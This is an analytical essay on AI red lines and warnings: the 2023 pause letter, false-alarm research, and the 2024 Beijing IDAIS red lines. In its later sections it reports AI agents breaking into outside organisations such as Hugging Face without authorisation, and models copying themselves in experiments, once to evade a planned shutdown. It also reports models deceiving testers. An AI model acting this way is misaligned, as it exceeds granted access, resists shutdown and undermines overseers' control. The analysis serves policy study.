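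The scheme is about showing what the sender intends, but KAIST would have had reason to give in even if it had doubted the researchers' motives, because it would have lost the visits whatever those motives were.

Besides refusing to visit, researchers can refuse to review papers. In 2018, more than 3,000 people pledged not to submit to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge readers. It still launched the following January because it could find enough other authors and reviewers. Well-known scientists can also refuse to endorse a company's safety work or sit on its advisory board, which matters most to a company whose reputation is still uncertain.

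Publishing a verdict is probably the most useful option for a campaign group. The group can announce in advance the date on which it will judge whether a named company has crossed a line, and the test it will use. Nobody else has to cooperate, and if the group stays silent on that date, everyone can see that it broke its word. The group also risks its reputation, because a careless verdict would make people doubt the next one.

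The ICRC could publicly name a weapon that it believes has crossed the line against machines targeting people. It usually raises such matters with governments in confidence, which helps it get access to prisoners and battlefields. It might lose some of that access by making a public accusation, and people would take the accusation seriously because of that risk.

Resignation is different because an official or researcher can do it only once. If she announces beforehand what would make her leave, her employer can still avoid losing her. If she leaves without warning, she shows she is sincere but gives up her access and any influence over the next decision.

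### Laboratories that can do without the boycotters

A leading AI company is much less exposed than KAIST to a boycott by outside professors, because it depends on its own staff for research. It also owns or rents its computers and sells to customers who have never heard of the signatories.

Suppose, as before, that the company gains 4 by crossing a line, and that each tenth of its technical staff who leave reduces that gain by 1. It will cross unless it expects more than four tenths of them to leave. If one engineer in a staff of 1,000 resigns alone, she gives up her salary and reduces the company's gain by 0.01. Like the men facing Schelling's robber, the engineers have power only if they can rely on one another.

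Staff at a leading AI laboratory have coerced their employer at least once. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within a week. The threat was easy to carry out because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Helen Toner, a co-author of *Decoding Intentions*, was one of the directors they defeated. But the staff were defending the company's leadership and the value of their own shares, and nobody has organised anything on that scale to enforce a safety limit.

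In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025. Even a successful protest may need repeating if a company's incentives change.

Some people have since put their jobs at risk. In April 2025 Microsoft fired two employees who had interrupted its anniversary celebrations to protest against its work for the Israeli military. In September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited the newspaper's reporting. Months of staff protest may have made the company more willing to investigate, but the published evidence seems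 to have influenced its decision more.

Also in September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing advanced AI. Trazzi asked DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if other companies did too. Neither company agreed. Like Schelling's bards, the two men could harm only themselves, but they lacked the bards' advantage of an audience that would blame the target.

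Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Unlike Walsh and his colleagues, Anthropic had a customer that could retaliate. The Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has used Claude in its war against Iran, so the department evidently still had a use for the model.

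OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, thought the company had not deliberated enough about these limits and resigned about a week later. OpenAI kept the agreement.

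## The 2023 pause letter and the charge of crying wolf

When Walsh and his colleagues wrote to KAIST in 2018, they said they would boycott the university until it gave way. The best-known open letter about AI, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months but did not say what the signatories would do if the laboratories refused. No laboratory announced a pause, and three years later critics were citing the letter as a reason to dismiss new warnings.

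### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If that could not happen quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

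The letter made one demand of developers and a second of governments in case the first failed. The signatories threatened no penalty of their own, such as refusing to work with a company that carried on or to review its papers. More than 1,100 people had signed when Kahn (2023) reported the launch, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 30,000. At least three signatories worked at DeepMind, one of the letter's targets, but they were researchers who had no power to stop its training runs.

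The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites as a precedent the scientists who halted recombinant DNA experiments before the Asilomar conference of 1975. Those scientists stopped work that they and their colleagues were doing, but few of the people who signed the 2023 letter were training giant models, so they had little work of their own to stop.

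Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had never expected the letter to bring an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). Musk said in June 2023 that he hadn't thought anyone would agree and had signed "for the record" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). This makes it harder to call the letter a failure, since it did start the conversation Tegmark wanted. But companies that learn its backers didn't expect a pause have less reason to take the next demand literally. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already guessed that the letter was probably meant to start a conversation.

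### Whether anyone crossed the line

The institute never settled what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Its FAQ suggested judging a model by the computation used to train it and pausing above some threshold, but gave no number.

Google probably crossed the line. It said in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini, and when it announced the largest version that December, it reported scores slightly above GPT-4's on most tests. OpenAI may have avoided crossing the line for reasons of its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Nobody outside the company could check this, because no laboratory had agreed to the verification the letter asked for.

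*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) claims that none of the executives who signed the letter, including Musk, abided by the plan. This is doubtful given the letter's wording. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, but by xAI's own account its first model was weaker than GPT-4. Still, Musk asked others to slow down and announced a competing company four months later, which leaves him open to a charge of inconsistency that nobody could make against a professor who signed.

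No government imposed a moratorium either. Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, argues that a moratorium would require every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. It adds that rival states would not trust one another enough to stop or to allow inspections, and that nobody could force a large state to comply. The group had made the same argument in a journal about a year and a half earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the letter, raised a simpler version of this objection in 2023, saying that the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in the United States.

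Governments did act in other ways. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) listed an American executive order on safety testing, a declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the EU AI Act. He also admitted that companies had, if anything, sped up. The letter deserves little credit for the EU law, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Kayser-Bril thinks talk of distant catastrophe instead drew politicians away from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.

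### Being ignored and being wrong

An issuer in this position can lose credibility in two ways. People may see her as powerless because she told companies to stop and they carried on, or as wrong because she said harm would come and it hasn't. Only the second is a forecasting error. A doctor can be right about cigarettes even if her patient keeps smoking.

Journalists and critics often confuse the letter's demand for a pause, which companies ignored, with a forecast of disaster that failed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) avoided this mistake, reporting that the organisers had lost the battle over a pause but might be winning a longer one over public opinion. The Internet Governance Project made it in June 2026, when it described the letter as a call to pause before runaway AI destroyed humanity and observed that three years later "humans are still around". The letter gave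 no date for any disaster. It argued that AI can pose profound risks and asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, and the institute's FAQ allowed that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong".

Leaving out the date gave the signatories only limited protection, because critics can supply a date of their own. People who warn of a danger can often argue that their warning prevented it. When little went wrong in January 2000, many people decided that computers had never had a problem handling the new year, but engineers had spent years repairing them. The signatories cannot make a similar argument about a pause in 2023, because nobody paused.

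How much a quiet period should count against a warner depends on the probability she gave. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the warner is right and that a sceptic who puts the risk at zero is right. If the warner gave the harm a probability *q* of happening by now, and it hasn't happened, the reader's confidence in her should fall from 50% to

(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

The table applies this to three real forecasts of human extinction. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the first, about nuclear war, in 1963, and Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* quotes it as an example of doomsayers' poor record. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made the second in September 2026, putting the risk from AI at more than 10% over the next decade. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports the third, from a group of forecasters with unusually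 good records.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of extinction | If nothing happens by | Confidence in the forecaster, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Russell | 75% before 2000 | 2000 | 20% |
| Hubinger | 10% within ten years | 2029 | 49% |
| Hubinger | 10% within ten years | 2036 | 47% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 2100 | 49.9% |

(The row for 2029 assumes the risk is spread evenly over the decade.) Bertrand Russell deserved to lose a good deal of credibility by 2000. Hubinger will deserve to lose almost none by 2029, or even by 2036, because he thinks survival is by far the more likely outcome. The 2023 letter gave no probability, so nobody can say how much credibility its signatories should lose after three quiet years.

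People who give low probabilities can lose credibility even if no forecast has failed yet. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, told The Irish Times that such predictions are guesses. She points out that nine expert forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while the superforecasters' numbers were far lower, and concludes that "we are clueless".

### Old warnings as a reason to ignore new ones

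The most powerful person to use the argument was David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he announced in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In his post, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he was specifically disputing the prediction that the leading model would improve itself rapidly and leave its rivals behind. He said that the best models were instead clustering around similar scores, but that this could change.

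The 2023 letter had not predicted any such take-off. The prediction's supposed failure was also only one reason for the official mood that summer. OpenAI had just released GPT-5 to a poor reception, and Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that preparing for very powerful AI would now seem less urgent to policymakers. If so, the people who warned about AI lost influence because of a disappointing product that they hadn't made.

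In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Small (2026) reported that Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using safety warnings to obtain rules that suited it. This complaint is about motive, and Anthropic would have faced it even if every earlier warning had come true.

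Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous since OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had worried about uses such as fake news, but it released the full model nine months later. When Anthropic went on to sell a version of Mythos with safeguards, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who had signed the 2023 letter, recalled GPT-2 in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* and called the episode a routine. His complaint is partly about inconsistency, since a company said a product was too dangerous to release and then released it. Anthropic can answer that the safeguards made the difference. This complaint doesn't apply to campaigners who have no models to release.

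Commentators dismissed warnings about AI most widely after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted some of what Coxon said about the companies but thought that constant attention to extinction had made matters worse. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable, because most predictions by people who work there have been wrong. In October, Jones (2026) listed earlier alarms about lost jobs and loss of control in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* and wrote that "none of that has come to pass".

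Jones's list also includes Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Musk's promise to put a man on Mars. These were sales talk, and most AI safety campaigners had nothing to do with them. Similarly, Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) sets fear of AI beside nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, though it grants that each prediction needs judging on its own merits. The Internet Governance Project cited the 2023 letter to dismiss a statement from Anthropic, which had not organised the letter. This is the best evidence so far that a failed warning or an ignored red line damages later ones, even those from other people, though a critic who cites an old letter may already have made up his mind.

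The clearest claim that the pause letter hurt its own signatories came in September 2023, when Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection, told Axios that they had undermined their credibility with AI developers and were "virtue signaling". He objected to the letter's tone, which he took to claim that only its authors cared about humanity. His objection resembles the dislike some voters feel for a president who makes threats, whether or not he carries them out. Hoffman is hardly neutral, since Inflection is an AI company.

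### Signs that the warners have kept their audience

Later appeals have not struggled to find supporters, which suggests that the 2023 letter did not badly damage its issuers. A one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, published two months after the letter, was signed by Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the letter. The institute's statement against building superintelligence, launched in October 2025, gathered more than 100,000 signatures, over three times as many as the letter. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a further letter, with weightier backing, that called for international coordination on the tools for slowing AI. Signing takes little effort, however, and a list of supporters can't show how many people stopped listening.

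Politicians still want to work with the institute. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to partner with it on protecting families from harmful AI companions. In September six governments co-sponsored a forum with it on autonomous weapons. Both subjects are narrower than the pause and closer to present harms.

The response to Coxon is harder to explain if repeated warnings lose their effect. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that his claims were nothing new, yet they set off a frenzied political debate. According to Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, American politicians seized on the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses. Musk and Altman both backed calls to slow down. Coxon had also given up a job at a leading company, which is better evidence of sincerity than signing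 a letter, although Big Technology notes that speaking out can lead to a good career.

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into the website Hugging Face while pursuing a goal in a test. That summer the Trump administration also restricted several advanced models, less than a year after Sacks had declared the doomers wrong. Officials acted because they thought particular models were dangerous, and nothing suggests that the 2023 letter made them more or less willing to do so. Audiences seem to care much more about new evidence of danger than about the track record of the people warning them.

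Polls don't show a penalty for false alarms either. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a national panel of American adults, surveyed between 2023 and 2025, to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, but the difference came from one item, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences, which agrees with the letter's warning.

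The survey also groups scientists who build AI with those who warn about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' belief in the competence and trustworthiness of scientists in general fell somewhat between 2023 and 2024, though it remained high. To measure whether the warners lost public trust, a pollster would have to ask about them by name, before and after a letter that went unheeded.

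### False alarms about tornadoes

Researchers have studied the cry-wolf effect most closely in weather warnings. The US National Weather Service warns people in a small area that a tornado is likely within the next hour or so, then checks whether one came. About three quarters of these warnings are false alarms. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can ask whether people who get more false alarms protect themselves less.

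Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that false alarms probably do make people more likely to ignore later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), they analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for differences such as strength. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The study's strength is that it counts real casualties, but it could not observe whether people had ignored a warning.

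Two later studies of residents reached different results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) and found that those in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to take protective action. But the actual ratio did not predict people's estimates of it, so it isn't clear how the false alarms could have deterred them. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the south-eastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found no relation between a county's false-alarm ratio and people's protective action. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

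How accurate people believe warnings are may matter more than how accurate they actually are. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would respond to a hypothetical warning. The study counted missed tornadoes as errors along with false alarms, so a forecaster who withholds a warning to protect her reputation can still lose trust if a tornado strikes.

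Evacuating for a hurricane disrupts people's lives far more than spending an hour in the basement. In 1996 the authorities told people on the South Carolina coast to leave ahead of two hurricanes, both of which came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents afterwards for *Crying Wolf* (1998) and found that the first false alarm had little effect on whether people left the second time.

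*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, on advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Giving participants the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

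These studies suggest that false alarms reduce trust in a warner, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. Most Americans in tornado-prone areas still take notice of a weather service whose tornado warnings are wrong three times out of four.

### How far this carries over to AI

One in four Weather Service warnings comes true, usually within the hour, and everyone can see the damage. AI scientists who forecast human extinction can never build up a record like that. Nobody would be left to count a correct forecast, so even a good forecaster's record would consist entirely of false alarms.

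A family that shelters needlessly loses only part of an evening, but a six-month pause would also have cost companies a great deal of money and might have lost them their lead. People who face larger losses have more reason to look for grounds to doubt a warning, and an old false alarm is a convenient one. The evacuation study offers some reassurance, but it covers one state and one summer.

People also judge a warning by the motive behind it. Nobody suspects the Weather Service of profiting from tornadoes. Ingram, in *Anthropic’s new Mythos model*, compares Anthropic to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in a wolf company. He adds that people who tell the story tend to forget that the wolf does come in the end and eats the sheep. In the fable, the villagers' disbelief harms them more than it harms the boy.

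The experiment with the frost forecasts suggests that people who warn about AI should state probabilities, as Hubinger did. But a weather forecaster's 30% is based on thousands of similar nights, and Big Technology objects that a percentage makes guesswork about extinction look like mathematics. People who warn about AI could earn more trust by forecasting smaller harms and giving dates. If the 2023 signatories had written that AI agents would break into an outside company's systems by the end of 2026 without being told to, they could now cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that they were right.

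## The five red lines scientists drew in Beijing in 2024

The 2023 pause letter drew one line, at the power of GPT-4, and its organisers never settled how to measure that power. In March 2024 a smaller group, mostly scientists, met in Beijing and instead listed five things that AI systems should not do, or should not be able to do, from copying themselves to launching cyberattacks. AI systems have since arguably crossed two of these lines. For the other three, the public evidence is too thin or the wording too loose to tell.

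### The statement and its signatories

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The second meeting produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reported 24 signatories, while the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Robert Trager also signed; he and Vavreck had studied audience costs, the political costs of backing down.

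Each line begins with what no AI system should do. The table gives the rest of the wording and the situation in late 2026.

| Subject | No AI system should … | Breached? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Arguably, for copying. Not shown for improvement |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Cannot be judged |
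| Weapons | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or else "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention" | Cannot be judged |
| Cyberattacks | "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Arguably, and on the strongest evidence of the five |
| Deception | "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is "to cross any of the preceding red lines" | Cannot be judged |

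The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a system could breach them without ever doing the thing in question.

The signatories mostly asked governments to enforce the lines. They wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and regulators to adopt matching rules. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

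Only governments could impose the loss of market access, so the statement is a demand on governments. The signatories promised nothing, although some could have. Zhang Peng runs Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and Li Hang heads research at ByteDance. AI Safety in China pointed out that the statement had no binding requirements, so it committed neither company to any concrete safety measure.

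The scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a third meeting, held in Venice that September, which worked on ways to prevent a breach. It ended with IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, whose signatories wanted developers to prove to their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as those drawn in Beijing.

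### Models that copied themselves

Three months after Venice, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the self-replication line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) connected two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to programs that let them run commands on a computer. They told each system to replicate itself and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9. Neither model ever refused. In one failed trial, the system shut down the process running its own model.

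The team used downloadable models because a copy of a model such as OpenAI's o1 would still depend on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI and Google had tested their own, more capable models and reported the lowest level of risk. Pan and colleagues suspected that those tests had not brought out everything the models could do. Their program was much like the companies', except that it made the model plan three steps ahead and list what it did not yet know.

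In March 2025 the Fudan team published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 systems ten times each. This time the copy had to run in a separate virtual machine, which the system had to log in to obtain, and the researchers had deliberately left some of the necessary software off the installation list. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, although the paper gives the number as nine at one point. One successful model was small enough to run on an ordinary personal computer, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 trials. Judging by the models' release dates, the researchers think AI may have been able to do this by June 2024, three months after the Beijing statement.

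eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* reported the first result as the crossing of a critical "red line". Critics answered that copying files and starting a program is routine work for a model that can use a command line, and that anyone could switch off a copy sitting on a laboratory computer. Some wanted a harder test, in which the system would have to earn money and obtain its own computers. Pan and colleagues had acknowledged that test and left it for later work.

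These are good reasons not to be alarmed by the experiments, but they do little to rebut the claim of a breach, because the Beijing signatories said nothing about money or how difficult the copying had to be.

The better defence is that the researchers had told the systems to copy themselves, which is surely a form of approval. The line forbids copying without "approval and assistance". Read strictly, that makes copying a breach if either is missing, though a more lenient reading makes it a breach only if both are missing.

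| Did a person approve the copying? | Did a person assist? | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Breach | Allowed |
| No | Yes | Breach | Allowed |
| No | No | Breach | Breach |

The 2024 trials belong in the second row, so whether they breached the red line depends on how it is read. The 2025 trials might belong in the first row, because the researchers gave each system the ID and password it needed for the new machine, and a developer could call that assistance.

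The word "able" supports the opposite reading. The instruction prompted the systems to copy themselves but did not teach them how. A system that can copy itself on a person's instruction can presumably also do so on an instruction hidden in a web page, a danger that Pan and colleagues raise. On this reading, the systems crossed the line as soon as they had the ability, regardless of who gave the order.

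Pan and colleagues also report cases from the fourth row. While working on an unrelated task, a system found signs that people planned to shut it down and copied itself to another machine without explicit instructions. This comes closest to a clear breach, but the researchers had built the scenario to see whether it would happen. An outside team would have to replicate the result before the matter could be settled.

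### AI that improves AI

The first line also covers self-improvement, which the signatories said includes creating new AI systems at least as capable as the original. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. If they are only close, nobody has crossed this part of the line yet.

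It will be hard to tell when somebody crosses one of these lines. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, the model was too capable for most of the company's automated tests of autonomy to be useful. Anthropic relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five first answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, concluded that they had been thinking of an easier standard or had since changed their minds, and counted none of the 16 as saying yes.

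The qualifier makes a breach even harder to establish for self-improvement than for copying. If an AI system designs, trains and tests its successor, and an executive signs a form before the training starts, she has given explicit approval, and her company has given assistance by supplying the computers. Both readings of the qualifier allow this, although it is surely close to what the signatories feared.

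### Agents that broke into other organisations

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had hacking exercises to complete, but nobody had authorised them to attack these organisations.

A developer could still dispute a breach by arguing that an agent doing a hacking exercise is following an instruction and so isn't acting autonomously, or by asking for proof of "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The first argument is weak, because the agents chose their real targets themselves. The second is stronger if the question is how much harm the intrusions did. But this line also forbids the ability to do such harm, and an agent that can get into a company's systems uninvited very probably has that ability, whether or not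 it used it this time.

In early June the US Commerce Department placed controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking capabilities, and it had removed them by 9 July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The brief also cites a Reuters report that China was considering export controls on its own models. The American controls are the closest any government has come to enforcing one of the five red lines. As the Beijing wording would require, they restricted products because of what the products could do, before anyone had shown serious harm. But they lasted about a month at most, and there is no sign that the Commerce Department had the scientists' statement in mind.

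Some of the Beijing signatories now seem to assume this ability exists. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University all signed the declaration from the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). They expect groups with little technical skill to gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, and they call on governments to stop those abilities from spreading. In 2024 they had said that no AI system should be able to carry out harmful attacks by itself.

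### Power, weapons and deception

Only the line on power seeking is limited to a system's own actions, and it depends entirely on the word "unduly". An agent that breaks into a company's network has certainly gained access that nobody gave it. If it did so to pass a test, people will disagree about whether this was power seeking or a reckless way of doing an assigned task. Ordinary software assistants also gain some influence whenever a user gives them another password. Neither Fudan study was designed to measure undue influence, and it isn't obvious how anyone would measure it.

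For weapons, the difficulty is partly a lack of public evidence. The London signatories said in 2026 that the risk of biological misuse was "not far behind" the threat from hacking, which suggests they don't think AI has reached the same point there. David Manheim, a researcher who writes about AI policy and catastrophic risk, thinks AI models can already guide a novice in making chemical weapons and that companies test mainly for biological ones. His opponents answer that a mass attack needs industrial quantities, controlled ingredients and laboratory skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $30 million on a sarin plant in the early 1990s, but the plant leaked.

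The wording of the weapons line doesn't fit this argument well. The signatories wrote about the ability to "design" weapons, but terrorists can choose from decades-old designs and lack the means to make them. A model that explained how to run a weapons plant safely might not breach the first half of the line. The second half mentions the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which forbid production but bind states. A developer could also always say that its model's help wasn't substantial.

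The people checking an AI system will not know if it crosses the line on deception, because crossing it means consistently misleading them. Researchers have caught OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude lying, which shows that these models can deceive people but also that the deception failed on those occasions. The fourth IDAIS meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, concluded that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a later appeal to governments, also refers to systems that have behaved deceptively. Both are general judgements by people who were already worried, and neither claims that any system fools its designers consistently.

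### Words that need a judge

Each of the five lines has a qualifier that a developer can use to deny a breach, much as leaders use vague wording to avoid carrying out their threats.

The lines would be absurd without their qualifiers. A ban on all copying would stop an engineer from asking an agent to install itself on a second server, and a ban on any increase in influence would cover almost every useful agent. Laws also use words like "substantial" and "serious", which work because courts decide what they mean in each case. The Beijing signatories had no court and did not appoint a panel to rule on alleged breaches.

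The scientists proposed a way round this problem that would put the burden of proof on developers. If a developer has to show that its system will not cross a line, "cannot be judged" counts against the developer. Most of the uncertain verdicts in the first table would then become failures. But without a regulator to apply this rule, developers get the benefit of the doubt.

The signatories also wanted scientists to turn the lines into precise tests before there was a meaningful risk of a breach. If the Fudan team is right about June 2024, scientists had very little time to do so.

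### Who was blamed

Hardly anyone seems to have been blamed for breaching the Beijing lines specifically. Two web searches combining "IDAIS" and "Beijing red lines" with "crossed", "breached" and "violated" returned no excerpt in which anyone cited the statement to criticise the signatories, a government or a developer. The searches covered only excerpts from general web results, not research archives or news databases, so they may well have missed some criticism. But if people regularly held companies to the statement, even two simple searches should have found an example.

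Other evidence fits this silence. The first Fudan paper has "red line" in its title and mentions "many international consensus statements", but its reference list omits the Beijing one. Manheim's inventory of lines that AI has already crossed also leaves it out. The one early criticism, in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'*, expressed doubt in March 2024 that several of the lines could hold, but did not blame anyone for a breach.

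One reason may be that it is unclear whom to punish when a line is crossed. Each line is a rule for AI systems, and nobody can punish an AI system. Alibaba published the Qwen model that copied itself, but the Fudan researchers built the program around it and ordered it to replicate. Alibaba could say it never gave that order, and the researchers could say they were only running a test. He Jiankui, by contrast, was one identifiable scientist, and nobody else could be held responsible for deciding to start the pregnancies.

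The signatories have also never announced a breach. They came close in Shanghai in 2025, when they warned of systems that can undermine their creators' control, which is close to what the deception line forbids. But they proposed new red lines instead of saying an existing one had been crossed. Tsinghua University's account of the London declaration does not mention the Beijing lines. It is hard for a critic to accuse a company of defying the Beijing statement when its signatories have not made that accusation themselves.

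The signatories don't appear to have suffered any consequences when their demand went unanswered. The London meeting still attracted prominent scientists, and Bengio and Russell went on to back the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The argument about demands predicts this, but the evidence for it is weak. Most people have probably never heard of the statement, and it is hard to distinguish them from people who knew it was ignored and didn't hold that against the signatories.

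### Manheim and von Wendt on drawing more lines

Crossing red lines without consequence may also weaken the idea of a red line itself. Early in 2026, Manheim argued that AI had crossed nearly every plausible line anyone had proposed. In his account, people expect that when a dangerous ability appears, everyone will notice and something will change, but each time companies release it and everyone argues about definitions. He compared this to a town that responds to a falling reservoir by lowering the sign that marks the lowest safe level.

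Manheim supports red lines backed by enforcement, but he objects that every line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful. He worries that if an AI-assisted chemical attack killed dozens of people, the public would treat it as one more crossed line rather than the unmistakable alarm it should be.

One of the early proposals he mentioned was by Karl von Wendt, a German writer on AI risk, who had asked in 2022 how people could decide when to stop. Von Wendt agreed that lines nobody respects are useless and that too many of them could make people numb. But he thought the failures so far proved only that people must do more to define lines and agree on them. Giving up, he said, would be like abolishing criminal law because somebody had committed a murder. He also thought red lines should govern human decisions, such as how much computing power a developer may use or which safety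 tests it must run first.

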